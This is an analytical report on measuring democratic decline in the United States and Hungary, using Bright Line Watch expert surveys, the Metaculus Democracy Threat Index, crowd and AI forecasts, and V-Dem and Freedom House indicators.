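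Some of the recovery seems to reflect real events. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) suggests that Republican defeats in the November 2025 elections reassured experts that the opposition could still win. The share of experts who thought the courts effectively limited the executive rose from 18% in September 2025 to 32% in February–March 2026, after the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs.

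Experts may also have got used to the new situation. Bright Line Watch found signs of a similar shift among the public in July 2026, when Democrats rated US democracy in 2017 at 63, compared with the 56 Democrats had given it at the time. If experts' memories of normal politics shift in the same way, a rating of 60 in 2026 may reflect a worse situation than a 60 would have in 2020.

Small changes in the average rating, such as the rise from 57 to 60 between the two 2026 surveys, are weak evidence that US democracy has changed, because one weekend's news can apparently move the average by four points. During the winter survey, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, without approval from Congress. Experts who answered before the raid gave US democracy an average of 60, and those who answered afterwards gave it 56, even though experts considered the raid a less serious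 threat to democracy than many other recent events.

The surveys' main advantage is speed. Bright Line Watch had measured a 12-point drop by 10 February 2025, three weeks after the inauguration and 13 months before V-Dem published its scores for that year. Its repeated surveys also showed that almost all of the decline came in the first few months, which an annual score cannot reveal. These measurements are more useful for recognising erosion already under way than any of the group's forecasts.

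The questions about particular principles are more helpful than the overall rating for identifying which checks have weakened. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the share of experts who thought the United States mostly or fully met the standard that government agencies don't punish political opponents fell by 49 percentage points. The share who thought it met the same threshold for the legislature's ability to limit the executive fell by 35 points. By July 2026, 55% of experts described the country as having free and fair elections with only moderate checks on power, and 41% described it as having unfair elections and weak checks.

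### Whether the panel leans left

Conservative critics think the surveys reflect the politics of their respondents. Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing* cites the news-rating website Media Bias/Fact Check, which places Bright Line Watch left of centre and says it emphasises anti-democratic trends under conservative leaders.

The panel very probably leans left, as American social scientists generally do. Bright Line Watch collects no demographic information from its experts, to protect their anonymity, so it can't show how far the panel leans or weight the answers to correct for it. The events it asks about also give critics some support. All nine of the November 2024 forecasts in the accuracy study concerned Trump, his administration or a Senate that his party was about to control. This is partly unavoidable, since a survey about threats to checks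 on the executive will mostly cover the incoming administration.

However, the experts' ratings differ from those of Democratic voters, which suggests that the experts are not simply reporting their party's mood. In July 2026, experts rated US democracy at 60, close to the 59 from Republicans and well above the 50 from Democrats. After the 2020 election, Democrats' ratings rose from about 50 to above 60 and Republicans' fell from about 60 to below 50, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans are not confident in election integrity*. The article's claim that expert ratings didn't budge is slightly too strong, because the experts' rating was 61 just before that election and never fell below 66 while Biden was president.

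A partisan could read that increase as relief that a Democrat had won. Brendan Nyhan, another co-director, said in the Niskanen Center's *Threats to democracy in the 2nd Trump administration* that he thinks experts were reassured because voters had been able to remove Trump and because the attempt to overturn the result on January 6 failed. Both explanations fit the numbers, but the November 2024 survey is harder to explain by partisanship, since the experts' rating fell by only two points after Trump won and their forecast for 2027 became more optimistic.

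Experts have criticised Democrats too, though less severely. In February 2025, 47% considered Biden's pardon of his son Hunter a threat to democracy, and 42% said the same of his pardons for other relatives. Fewer than 10% called any of Biden's listed actions a serious or extraordinary threat, while more than 40% said so of six of Trump's. The gap could reflect the experts' bias or real differences between the actions. Pardoning a relative is a smaller attack on checks and balances than firing at least 12 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required notice.

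The forecasts allow a better test of bias than the ratings, because a biased forecaster will be wrong in a predictable direction. The experts were too pessimistic. Little could not tell whether they expect bad news in general or specifically from Trump, since only nine of the 82 events in the original set were not clearly negative, too few for a comparison. The one event that happened despite a median forecast below 50% was the indictment of a Democratic president's son, which is suggestive but only a single case.

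The answer also matters for the next administration. If the experts are pessimistic about every president, the adjustment for pessimism should keep working whoever wins in 2028. If they are pessimistic mainly about Trump, applying the same adjustment to forecasts about a Democratic president would understate the risk. Bright Line Watch could find out which is true by asking about similar actions under presidents of both parties and including more events that would be good for democracy.

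## The Democracy Threat Index and forecasts by the public and by AI

Bright Line Watch surveys its experts only a few times a year. On 11 December 2025 the group launched the U.S. Democracy Threat Index on Metaculus, where anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any time. By August 2026, 11 of the events it covers had happened, including the five that forecasters rated most likely. Nobody can yet say how accurate the forecasts are, because very few questions can end in a "No" before 31 December 2026. But forecasters can overlook an event for months after it happens.

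### How the index works

The index has 39 questions about specific events. Bright Line Watch matched them to the democratic principles in its surveys, which range from fair elections to honest government statistics. Forecasters give one probability that each event will happen in 2025–2026 and another for 2027–2028. Metaculus also filled in the answers for 2021–2024 to provide base rates (Metaculus, 2025). Metaculus offers $10,000 in prizes, a quarter of it for forecasts made around the dates of Bright Line Watch's surveys, so that researchers can compare the crowd with the experts.

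According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a mostly friendly blog post, Metaculus combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. Suppose five people forecast 40%, 35%, 20%, 15% and 10%, from oldest to newest. The ordinary median is 20%, but if those forecasts had weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median would be 15%.

The index value is the average probability across all the questions. An event that has happened counts as 100%, so the value for 2025–2026 combines damage already done with the risk of more. With 11 of 37 questions at 100%, the index cannot fall below about 30 even if forecasters think nothing else will happen. Every question also has the same weight, so three competitive races for governor or senator without a debate would raise the index as much as a losing presidential candidate who refused to concede.

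Forecasts for 2025–2026 also tend to fall as the deadline approaches. If an event has a 30% chance of happening during 2026 and the risk is constant, the chance falls to 13% if it hasn't happened by 11 August. Bright Line Watch adjusted for this and found that most forecasts had been fairly stable since January, but the chance that the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a senior Democrat had risen.

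### One question from wording to resolution

One of Bright Line Watch's principles is that military leaders stay politically neutral. To track it, the index has a question on whether an active-duty senior military leader will join an election campaign or take a civilian job in the executive branch. The detailed criteria also cover people who left active duty less than six months earlier.

Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral and Chief of Navy Reserve, filed to run for the House of Representatives on 20 January 2026, within six months of leaving active duty. Her filing made the answer to the question Yes, but the question was still open in July. Two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, then gave it probabilities of 100% and 99%, citing her candidacy. Metaculus checked and settled the question as Yes, when the crowd's forecast was 7%.

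The event was already six months old, so this only looks like a case of something very unlikely happening. The forecasters either hadn't heard about Lacore's campaign or hadn't read the criteria closely. A warning system that takes half a year to detect a public candidacy could easily miss less visible steps.

The case also has very little to do with executive aggrandizement. Lacore was seeking a seat in the legislature, and her candidacy did not weaken any check on the president.

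### The record so far

Bright Line Watch's most recent tally uses forecasts up to 11 August 2026. The table lists the 11 events that had happened and the chance that each will happen again in 2027–2028.

| Event in 2025–2026 | Crowd's forecast for 2027–2028 | Median of three AI forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Pardons or commutations for at least ten people affiliated with the president | 95% | 73% |
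| White House directs agencies to target three or more prominent critics | 85% | 82% |
| Federal investigations of at least five leading universities | 85% | 85% |
| Government seeks to revoke citizenship over conduct after naturalisation | 81% | 84% |
| Justice Department leaders bypass normal procedures to pursue a presidential opponent | 80% | 75% |
| Murder or attempted murder of two or more judges or legislators | 79% | 50% |
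| Justice Department leaders bypass normal procedures to protect the president or his allies | 75% | 76% |
| A federal court holds part of the executive branch in contempt | 75% | 79% |
| Congress passes new limits on voting or registration | 51% | 27% |
| Agency gives a firm a $100 million benefit after $1 million in spending linked to the president | 30% | 50% |
| Senior military leader joins a campaign or takes a civilian executive post | – | – |

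Four of these questions had resolved before the launch, so they do not test the public forecasts. The other seven include the five events that the crowd had rated most likely. That is a good result, but it depends on the date of the ranking. In an earlier set of forecasts, on the page for Metaculus' *Will a U.S. federal court hold any part of the executive branch…*, the two Justice Department events in the table were at 59% and 58%. What appears to be the question about prosecuting a senior Democrat was higher, at 62%, and that event had not happened by August.

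The crowd had given low probabilities to the remaining two events, Lacore's candidacy and the benefit to a firm. It put the second at 13%, but the Department of Homeland Security had awarded a contract worth over $100 million, without competition, to GEO Group, a private prison company that had given $1 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund linked to Trump. Here too, an AI forecaster pointed to an award that was already public. The crowd missed both events more because it monitored developments poorly than because it judged the future poorly.

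As with the experts' forecasts for Trump's second term, an early tally favours high probabilities, because Metaculus must usually wait until the period ends to record a No. A forecaster who gave every event a 90% chance would have a mean squared error of only 0.01 on the 11 events that happened. If none of the other 26 happened, the error across all 37 would be 0.57, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

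Bright Line Watch gives the crowd's August forecasts for eight of the open questions on which the crowd and the AI forecasters disagreed most. The probabilities range from 3% to 45% and add up to 1.84, so the crowd expected about two of the eight events to happen by the end of the year. The number that happen would be a weak test of these forecasts, because even if they were perfectly calibrated and the events were independent, there would be an 11% chance that none happened.

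### The November 2026 midterms

The midterms settled much of the uncertainty about the election questions. Experts and forecasters had agreed that officials or courts were extremely unlikely to block certification of a result over fraud or foreign interference. They gave a 2–5% chance that a party would get an opponent removed from the ballot for statewide office.

The election seems to have gone fairly normally. In September, the political scientist Frances Lee predicted that it would follow the usual pattern of midterms. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026), she says she was too cautious, because turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century and redrawn districts did not protect the president's party. *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026) reports a similar view among other political scientists.

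The forecasters disagreed more about whether at least two losing candidates for governor or senator in competitive races would refuse to concede. The crowd put the chance at 17%. The experts' forecast was 14% after correction for pessimism, and the AI forecasts were 26%, 37% and 42%.

Early reports were mixed on whether losing candidates were accepting defeat. The day after the vote, Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026) quoted a report in Wired that candidates who had predicted a rigged election appeared to be accepting defeat. A week later, Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quoted the New York Times as suggesting that failures to concede were more common than ever.

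In Alaska, Senator Dan Sullivan's campaign said he would not concede before the state certified the result (Rivas, 2026, *Sen. Dan Sullivan campaign says it won't concede Alaska Senate race*). He accepted his defeat a day after certification, while pointing to investigations that were still open (Hanson, 2026, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*). Whether he "refused to concede" depends on the deadline in the forecasting question. The same problem came up on 14 November 2024, when Anchorage Daily News' *Two Republicans who lost their Senate races refuse to concede* (2024) named Eric Hovde, who was considering a recount, and Kari Lake, who had appeared to acknowledge her defeat in a video the night before.

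Past elections don't show which forecast was most reasonable, because all the forecasts fall within the range that the 2020 and 2022 results imply. Bright Line Watch's *Concessions and non-concessions in the 2020 and 2022 elections for Congress* found that 11% of losing major-party candidates explicitly refused to concede or denied their defeat in 2020, and 4% in 2022. If there are 15 competitive races and each loser decides independently, the chance of two or more refusals is 50% at the 2020 rate and 12% at the 2022 rate.

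The question's wording matters even more. Only 77% of losing Senate candidates in those two elections publicly acknowledged defeat, and many of the rest made no statement. If silence counted as refusal, the chance of at least two refusals among 15 races would be about 89%. Because Sullivan conceded, the question now resolves Yes only if two other candidates meet the criteria.

### AI forecasters and the crowd

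Bright Line Watch compared the crowd with three AI systems that have done well in Metaculus tournaments. Mantic finished eighth among more than 550 people and AI systems in one tournament, and Preseen finished third among more than 1,200 in another. FutureSearch ranked sixth among more than 500 partway through a different tournament.

The table shows the largest disagreements for 2025–2026.

| Event | Crowd | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch |
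|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military leader joins a campaign (resolved Yes) | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% |
| Agency benefit after linked spending (resolved Yes) | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% |
| Investigation or prosecution of a senior Democrat announced | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% |
| Administration alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% |
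| Official tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% |
| Justice Department declines to act on a contempt referral | 24% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| President's net worth reaches four times its earlier value | 33% | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| Three or more competitive races without a debate | 18% | 34% | 43% | 53% |
| Two or more losing candidates refuse to concede | 17% | 42% | 26% | 37% |

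In the first six rows, Preseen or FutureSearch gave a high probability because it had found something that already seemed to qualify. Metaculus accepted the evidence in two of these cases. In the other four, Bright Line Watch did not think the evidence was strong enough to recommend a Yes. For example, the systems and the crowd had to decide whether the administration had "delayed" a statistic if it came out late because of a government shutdown.

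Evidence that holds up in two cases out of six is useful if a person checks it, because checking six claims takes far less work than monitoring 39 topics for two years, but it is much less useful as a forecast. Anyone who trusted Preseen's 98% would have believed that a state had almost certainly lost its protection for critics, when the crowd put the chance at 3%. Some of the other four cases could still resolve as Yes, and human forecasters had noticed some of the same ambiguity. A later version of Metaculus's page on defying court orders, *Will the U.S. President or another executive branch official…*, lists past cases that arguably qualify.

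The median AI forecast had a correlation of 0.30 with the crowd's across the 26 questions for 2025–2026 that were open when the systems made their forecasts, and 0.88 across 38 questions for 2027–2028. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what has already happened, which forecasters had to judge for 2025–2026 but not for 2027–2028. A few questions with a crowd forecast of 7% and an AI median of 99% can sharply lower a correlation.

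The 0.88 correlation also overstates the agreement. Many of the 2027–2028 questions concern events that happened in 2025–2026, such as the mass pardons, and almost everyone expects these events to happen again. Without those questions, the correlation falls to 0.65. Easy questions therefore account for a good part of the gap between 0.88 and 0.30, and disputes over past evidence probably explain most of the rest.

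Close agreement also does not mean that the forecasts are right. For 2027–2028, the crowd gives a 45% chance that an official will direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order, while the AI forecasts and the corrected expert forecast are all between 11% and 24%. The AI systems also differ. FutureSearch's average probability is 42%, compared with 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen. Over 38 questions, these averages imply about 16 events for FutureSearch and 12 for Preseen. Anyone will be able to check these totals against the outcomes at the start of 2029.

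### Forecasts of the experts' rating

Metaculus forecasters also predict how Bright Line Watch's experts will rate US democracy at the end of each year, though this question is not part of the index. In summer 2026, when the rating was 60, the crowd expected it to drop to 51 by the end of the year, which would be the lowest on record. Mantic and FutureSearch both expected 56.

The crowd made a similar mistake a year earlier. Bright Line Watch reports that the crowd expected a rating of 50 at the end of 2025 and Mantic expected 52. Both forecasts were too low, even compared with the 56 that experts gave after the US raid in Venezuela, though Mantic's was slightly closer.

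The forecast of 51 also now looks too low. Republican defeats in November 2025 seem to have raised the experts' ratings, and the party lost again in November 2026, in an election that political scientists have mostly praised. But the result will depend partly on events during the weeks of the survey, as it did with the raid.

### Problems with the questions and the crowd

Bright Line Watch chose all 39 questions, and critics think its choices reflect its politics. A commenter on Metaculus's launch post called the group left-wing academics who had listed things they feared from Trump and left out anything that might embarrass Democrats. One question asked whether Justice Department leaders had protected the president's family, and the commenter disputed the "No" answer for the Biden years, citing the plea deal that prosecutors offered Hunter Biden. Metaculus replied that it would reconsider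 calling the group nonpartisan, but noted that the group had also criticised Biden and that the index would test the group's experts against real outcomes.

Astral Codex Ten gives a subtler example. The questions about favours for companies mention spending on a cryptocurrency linked to the president, a route that mainly Republicans have used so far. It would be hard to prove that the question writers searched equally hard for routes that Democrats use. But the GEO Group case involved an ordinary political donation, which either party could receive. The index also records a Yes for 2023–2024 on prosecuting a prominent opponent of the president, presumably because of the charges against Trump under Biden.

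A biased choice of questions distorts the overall index more than the individual forecasts, because the index is an average across 39 events and depends on which events are included. A 5% forecast for a single event can be accurate regardless of why the question was chosen.

The scores for earlier years are especially doubtful because the authors wrote the questions in 2025 and then looked back to see which events had happened in 2021–2024. They chose things that worried them in 2025, some of which were worrying because they were new. Earlier years would therefore look safer even if democracy had been equally threatened in other ways. Comparing 2025–2026 with 2027–2028 is fairer, because the authors fixed the questions before most of that time had passed.

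Individual questions attract few forecasters. Their pages typically show about 100, and an early version of Metaculus' *How will Bright Line Watch experts rate US democracy…* (2025) shows only four. A few extreme forecasts have little effect on a median, but 100 partisans acting together could equal the whole existing crowd on a question, and the extra weight on recent forecasts would help them. Metaculus told Astral Codex Ten that it has good security against such attacks, and so far nobody seems to have had much reason to try one.

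A small crowd also makes changes in the index harder to interpret. The value for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in November and December 2025, began to fall in mid-December, and settled at 39%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters were reassured by the November elections or by a grand jury's refusal to indict Letitia James, the New York attorney general. However, the fall began just as the public launch and the prizes were attracting new forecasters. On the question about defying court orders, an early version of Metaculus' *Will the U.S. President or another executive branch official…* (2025) shows a forecast of 77% for 2025–2026 from 45 people. The forecast was 30% when 106 people had contributed. News and a change in who was forecasting may both explain some of this drop.

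Metaculus has annulled two questions, so neither will count toward anyone's accuracy. One was about the approval of large mergers after spending linked to the president. Preseen and FutureSearch cited past deals that might qualify, and Metaculus found that the criteria misdescribed the roles of the two agencies involved and depended on non-public information. The other was about deploying federal troops in three or more large cities. Metaculus mistakenly resolved it as Yes, annulled it, and relaunched it in July 2026. Both questions concern serious abuses, and dropping them leaves the record weighted toward events with clear public evidence.

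A precisely worded question can also measure the wrong events. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that courts sometimes remove a candidate from the ballot for good reasons, such as failing a residency requirement. A question about officials striking names from a ballot could count those removals but miss what happened in Turkey, where a university revoked the degree that Erdoğan's rival Ekrem İmamoğlu needed under the constitution to become president.

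One question on Bright Line Watch's list resolves as Yes if two betting markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, both give more than a 20% chance that a party will nominate a president who has already won two elections. This outcome depends on market prices rather than on an official's action, so anyone with enough money could try to bring it about.

### Do markets move too little?

*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026) concludes that prediction markets cannot register slow democratic decline. It follows nine forecasts about American democracy on Metaculus, Polymarket and the play-money site Manifold from October 2025 to March 2026. The median change was only three percentage points, while experts' ratings of US democracy supposedly fell by 14 points.

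The comparison fails because the 14-point fall ended in April 2025, before the nine forecasts began. The experts' ratings then rose slightly between September 2025 and March 2026. Over roughly the same months, five of the nine forecasts moved towards less danger, two moved towards more, and two did not move, so the crowd and the experts mostly agreed. The largest change was a 29-point fall in the forecast chance that the United States would still be a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term, but a proposed change to that question's criteria apparently caused 18 points of it.

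The article's explanation is that people won't lock up money for years to correct a wrong price. That applies only to Polymarket, which supplied one of the nine forecasts, since nobody stakes money on Metaculus or Manifold. The explanation also gets the direction of the error wrong. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen's study of 1,787 markets, which the article cites, found that traders price unlikely events too high when the outcome is far away. If so, a 3% price for an authoritarian takeover is more likely to be too high than too low.

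A small change in a forecast can also be the correct response to serious news. Suppose an event is twice as likely when a president is going to stay in power unlawfully as when he isn't. News of that event should double the odds, which raises a forecast of 40% to 57% but a forecast of 3% only to about 6%. A reader who looks only at percentage points will see a large reaction in the first case and almost none in the second.

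None of this proves that 3% is right. Checking that forecast would take hundreds of similar questions, because even if 100 independent events each had a 3% chance, there would be about a 1 in 12 chance of six or more happening. The index partly avoids this problem by including many events with a moderate chance of happening within two years, such as a contempt ruling, whose forecasts have more room to rise or fall.

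The forecast on Lacore's candidacy is the clearest example of one that should have changed but didn't. The answer had been public for six months, and forecasters could have corrected the 7% without tying up any money. Most likely, few people were paying attention to the question. If Metaculus showed how many forecasters had updated their forecasts on each question in the past month, readers could better tell whether a forecast was carefully considered or neglected.

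## Which signs came first in Hungary, the United States and other countries

In Hungary and the United States, the courts, the legislature or official watchdogs lost power while elections still worked much as before. Studies of many countries find roughly the same order, so weaker oversight of the executive should give earlier warning than election results. But researchers found these patterns by looking back at democracies they already knew had declined. Nobody seems to have tested how often the same signs would raise false alarms in democracies that stayed healthy.

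### Hungary from 2010

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in April 2010. That was enough to amend or replace the constitution without help from any other party, and the new government began using this power within three months.

| Date | Step | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Amendment gives the majority control over nominations to the Constitutional Court | Courts |
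| November 2010 | Amendment stops the court from reviewing most budget and tax laws | Courts |
| December 2010 | Media law lets a council of Fidesz nominees fine news outlets | Media |
| April 2011 | Parliament adopts a new constitution, in force from January 2012 | Constitution |
| September 2011 | Constitutional Court grows from 11 to 15 judges | Courts |
| Late 2011 | Law lowers judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 | Courts |
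| December 2011 | Electoral law cuts parliament from 386 to 199 seats and redraws the districts | Elections |
| March 2013 | Amendment cancels the Constitutional Court's rulings from before 2012 | Courts |
| April 2014 | Fidesz keeps two-thirds of the seats with 45% of the vote | Elections |
| June 2017 | Law makes civic groups with foreign funding register as such | Civil society |
| November 2018 | Owners hand more than 400 pro-government news outlets to one foundation | Media |

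Hungary's government started with the Constitutional Court, which could have struck down much of what followed. The electoral law came 20 months after the 2010 election. Hungarians first voted under it in 2014, so anyone who waited for a flawed election before raising the alarm would have waited four years.

Rohlfing and Wind (2022) argue in *Autocratic Legalism and the Measures of Democracy* that such lawful steps do their damage in combination. At the Hungarian news sites Index and Origo, government-friendly editors and journalists replaced critical ones while the sites kept their names, so the government did not need to close critical newspapers or jail reporters.

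### How long the indices took to register it

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* rates every country, while its *Nations in Transit* rates 29 countries from central Europe to central Asia in more detail.

| Rating | Change for Hungary | Year described | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Decline begins | 2010 | Years later |
| *Nations in Transit* | No longer a "consolidated democracy" | 2014 | 2015 |
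| *Freedom in the World* | From "free" to "partly free" | 2018 | February 2019 |
| V-Dem | Electoral democracy to electoral autocracy | 2018 (first given as 2019) | March 2020 |
| *Nations in Transit* | No longer any kind of democracy | 2019 | May 2020 |
| Polity | None: +10 until the data stop | 2018 | – |

Rohlfing and Wind consider V-Dem the best of the three at detecting legal erosion and credit it with the first warning about Hungary. V-Dem's current data do date the decline to 2010, but its annual reports began only in 2017, so nobody could have read those ratings at the time. Freedom House's downgrade in 2015 was probably the first that a diplomat would have seen. Both organisations stopped counting Hungary as a democracy in the spring of 2020, within about two months of each other and ten years after Orbán's victory.

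Polity's scores did not show Hungary's decline at all. Rohlfing and Wind explain that Polity's makers treat press freedom and the rule of law as results of formal democratic institutions, and so don't score them separately. Freedom House scores both in *Nations in Transit*, but it takes a simple average of seven categories, so stable election scores can hide a collapse in judicial independence. Its top class also covered twice as wide a range of scores as the others, so Hungary's score could fall further before the country lost that classification.

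V-Dem's more detailed scores have the opposite weakness. Rohlfing and Wind warn that an index this sensitive may count every setback as the start of autocratization, even though lowering the retirement age for judges, for example, is not always a step toward autocracy.

### Hungary after Orbán's defeat

V-Dem had classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy for eight years when voters removed Orbán in April 2026. The opposition can still win elections in an electoral autocracy, so it is not too late to respond after a country enters that class.

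Péter Magyar became prime minister on 9 May. In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) thinks Magyar's government is rebuilding democracy with energy and conviction, despite some stumbles. But in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele (2026) expects undoing the damage to be harder than defeating Orbán was. Poland's experience supports her view. Its governing party lost power in 2023, but the country was still below its 2015 level of democracy in 2025, according to Nord and colleagues.

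Magyar also has a supermajority, and his methods look a lot like Orbán's. In June 2026 his government limited prime ministers to eight years in office. *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) reports that the limit applies to Magyar himself and counts Orbán's past terms. By August he had forced out Orbán loyalists, including the president, according to *Ungarn* (Heitzer, 2026). *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026), an unsigned Global Rift commentary, says he also forced out the head of the Constitutional Court.

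Using a two-thirds majority to amend the constitution is hard to include in a checklist of warning signs because a government may do it either to damage democracy or to repair it. An alarm based on this sign would have been right about Hungary in 2010, but it would also go off in 2026, when the amendments may be repairing the damage. *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (Hanson, 2026) finds broad public support for the reversal, though analysts warn of a backlash.

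Whether the changes limit or expand executive power is more informative than how many there are. A term limit that binds the sitting prime minister reduces his power, even if he designed it to keep a rival out. A better test is whether Magyar will restrict what his own supermajority can do, a question Szijarto (2026) raises in *Will Hungary's Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?* V-Dem's ratings for 2026 should come out around March 2027.

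### The United States in 2025

Orbán worked mainly through parliament, while Donald Trump mainly used executive orders and dismissals, which Congress allowed. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders in 2025 compared with 49 laws, and almost all of the laws dealt with minor matters.

| Date in 2025 | Step | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Pardons for about 1,500 people over the January 6 attack | Courts |
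| 24 January | Dismissal of inspectors general across the government | Watchdogs |
| 27 January | Budget office orders a freeze on federal grants | Congress's control of spending |
| 7 February | Dismissal of the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects whistle-blowers | Watchdogs |
| 25 February | White House takes over the choice of reporters who follow the president | Media |
| March–April | Orders against law firms that had represented Trump's opponents | Courts |
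| September | Memorandum directs agencies against groups it links to "anti-American" views | Civil society |

The first five steps took 37 days. Counting new laws would have missed almost everything in this table, though it would have been a reasonable way to follow Hungary in 2011. In the United States, the more useful sign was a lack of oversight by Congress. V-Dem's experts rate how likely a legislature or another oversight body is to question the executive about wrongdoing, on a scale from 0 to 4. The US rating fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. A related rating, of whether the legislature investigates in practice, fell from 3.7 to 2.3.

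| V-Dem measure (0 to 1) | Before the decline | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |

Legislative constraints in the US fell by 29% by Nord and colleagues' figures, though they describe the loss as one-third. It was the largest one-year fall in that measure in US history. The score for the courts fell much less, but it is also the lowest since 1900.

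The Century Foundation, a US think tank, reached a similar result with a much simpler tool. Its Democracy Meter has 23 questions worth 100 points, and the US score fell from 79 in 2024 to 57 in 2025. More than half of that loss came from state institutions, a category that covers the executive, Congress, the courts and high-level corruption, where the score fell from 22 to 10 out of 30. The media, universities and civil society together lost six points, and rights lost four.

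The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person did most of the Century Foundation's scoring, and he scored 2024 in late 2025, when he already knew what had followed. The matching 57s are a coincidence, since the scales measure different things.

Both also show stable elections, but V-Dem's election ratings for 2025 still describe the 2024 vote. The Century Foundation reassessed elections for 2025 and kept their score at 12 out of 15, mainly because the states, rather than the federal government, run them.

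The indices differ more about the past. The Center for Systemic Peace had already cut the US Polity score from +10 to +5 by the end of 2020, just below its threshold for a democracy, and then raised it to +8 for 2021. V-Dem also recorded a substantial decline in Trump's first term, from 0.85 to 0.73 on its Liberal Democracy Index, but continued to class the country as a democracy. Relying on Polity alone would have been misleading, because it showed no trouble in Hungary after eight years of erosion but a lapse from democracy in the United States that lasted about a year.

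Bright Line Watch's surveys showed a steep fall about a year before The Century Foundation published its score in early 2026 and V-Dem followed in March.

### How V-Dem dates a decline

Comparing many countries requires a consistent rule for when each decline began. V-Dem uses one devised by Maerz and colleagues, which counts a fall of 0.01 in a year as the start if the total fall later reaches 0.10.

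Suppose a country scores 0.80 in 2020, then 0.78, 0.76, 0.73 and 0.69 over the next four years. The total fall passes 0.10 only in 2024. V-Dem would publish that score in March 2025 and date the start of the episode to 2021.

Real delays are similar. Nord and colleagues list eight countries that qualified for the first time with the 2025 data after a period of stability, including Italy, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. The first fall came a median of two years before 2025. Cambodia took nine years to qualify after its first fall because each year's decline was so small.

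The rule also relies on the Electoral Democracy Index, which leaves out the courts and the legislature. A leader who started with the judges, as Orbán did, could therefore do a great deal before the episode's recorded start.

A democracy counts as having broken down if it becomes a closed autocracy, holds an election as an electoral autocracy, or remains an electoral autocracy for five years. If it falls below the threshold for democracy but recovers before any of these happens, Maerz and colleagues call this a pre-empted breakdown and count the democracy as a survivor.

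### Which checks weaken first

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, looked for a common order in 69 completed episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. They sorted 31 V-Dem indicators into three groups by who holds the government to account: other state institutions, the media and civil society, or voters.

Researchers found that legislative and judicial checks tend to weaken first, followed by the media and civil society, and elections last, which is close to what happened in Hungary. They had expected pressure on the media and civil society to come first.

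Their method deserves some caution because it uses the indicators' levels to infer which fell first. For each pair of indicators, they compare the scores over the course of an episode. If voting rights score higher than judicial independence more than half the time, they infer that judicial independence fell earlier. But if voting rights stayed at 4 throughout and judicial independence stayed at 3, the method would still put judicial independence first, even though neither had fallen. Since almost every modern democracy lets all adults vote, some of the apparent order may just reflect which ratings are usually high.

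Comparisons between groups of countries suffer less from this problem, because the same indicators appear on both sides. The order was very similar whether or not the democracy survived. The clearest differences were in three indicators that weakened relatively early in democracies that broke down:

- questioning of the executive by the legislature and other oversight bodies
- the legislature's investigations
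- the independence of the body that runs elections

Two of these three have fallen sharply in the United States. This is concerning, but only seven of the 69 democracies survived, so one or two unusual survivors could have produced the difference. Legislative oversight may also recover faster than a captured court, since it can return when another party wins control of the legislature, and the president's party lost the November 2026 midterms.

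The order also depends on a country's experience with democracy. Where that experience was long, leaders tended to move earlier against the media, universities and civil society, perhaps because courts and electoral bodies were harder to capture. The United States fits this pattern only partly, since its ratings for academic freedom, the media and congressional oversight all fell in the same year. Annual scores cannot show which fell first, so the dated list of steps is more useful for establishing the order.

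Nord and colleagues report that among the 44 countries in decline in 2025, government censorship of the media had worsened in 32 and repression of civil society in 30, while oversight of the executive had weakened in only 19. These counts seem at first to contradict the finding that checks on the executive weaken first.

These figures count how often each tactic was used but don't show the order. They also depend on how V-Dem selects the countries. Free expression and association are part of the index that defines an episode, while legislative oversight is not, so countries that restrict the media are more likely to be on the list. Censorship may still be the most common tactic, but these figures overstate the gap between it and the others.

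### Conditions that make a decline more likely

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) examines separately what distinguishes democracies that avoid a decline and what distinguishes those that survive one. Earlier research had often merged these two questions.

| Condition | Avoiding a decline | Surviving one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judicial constraints | More likely | More likely |
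| Long democratic experience | More likely | More likely |
| Higher income | More likely | No clear link |
| Democratic neighbours | No clear link | More likely |
| Strong legislative constraints | No clear link | No clear link |

Countries with a larger population, a recent coup or an earlier episode of decline were more likely to begin a new episode. The United States fits the pattern of repeated decline, since V-Dem recorded one episode after 2016 and another from 2024.

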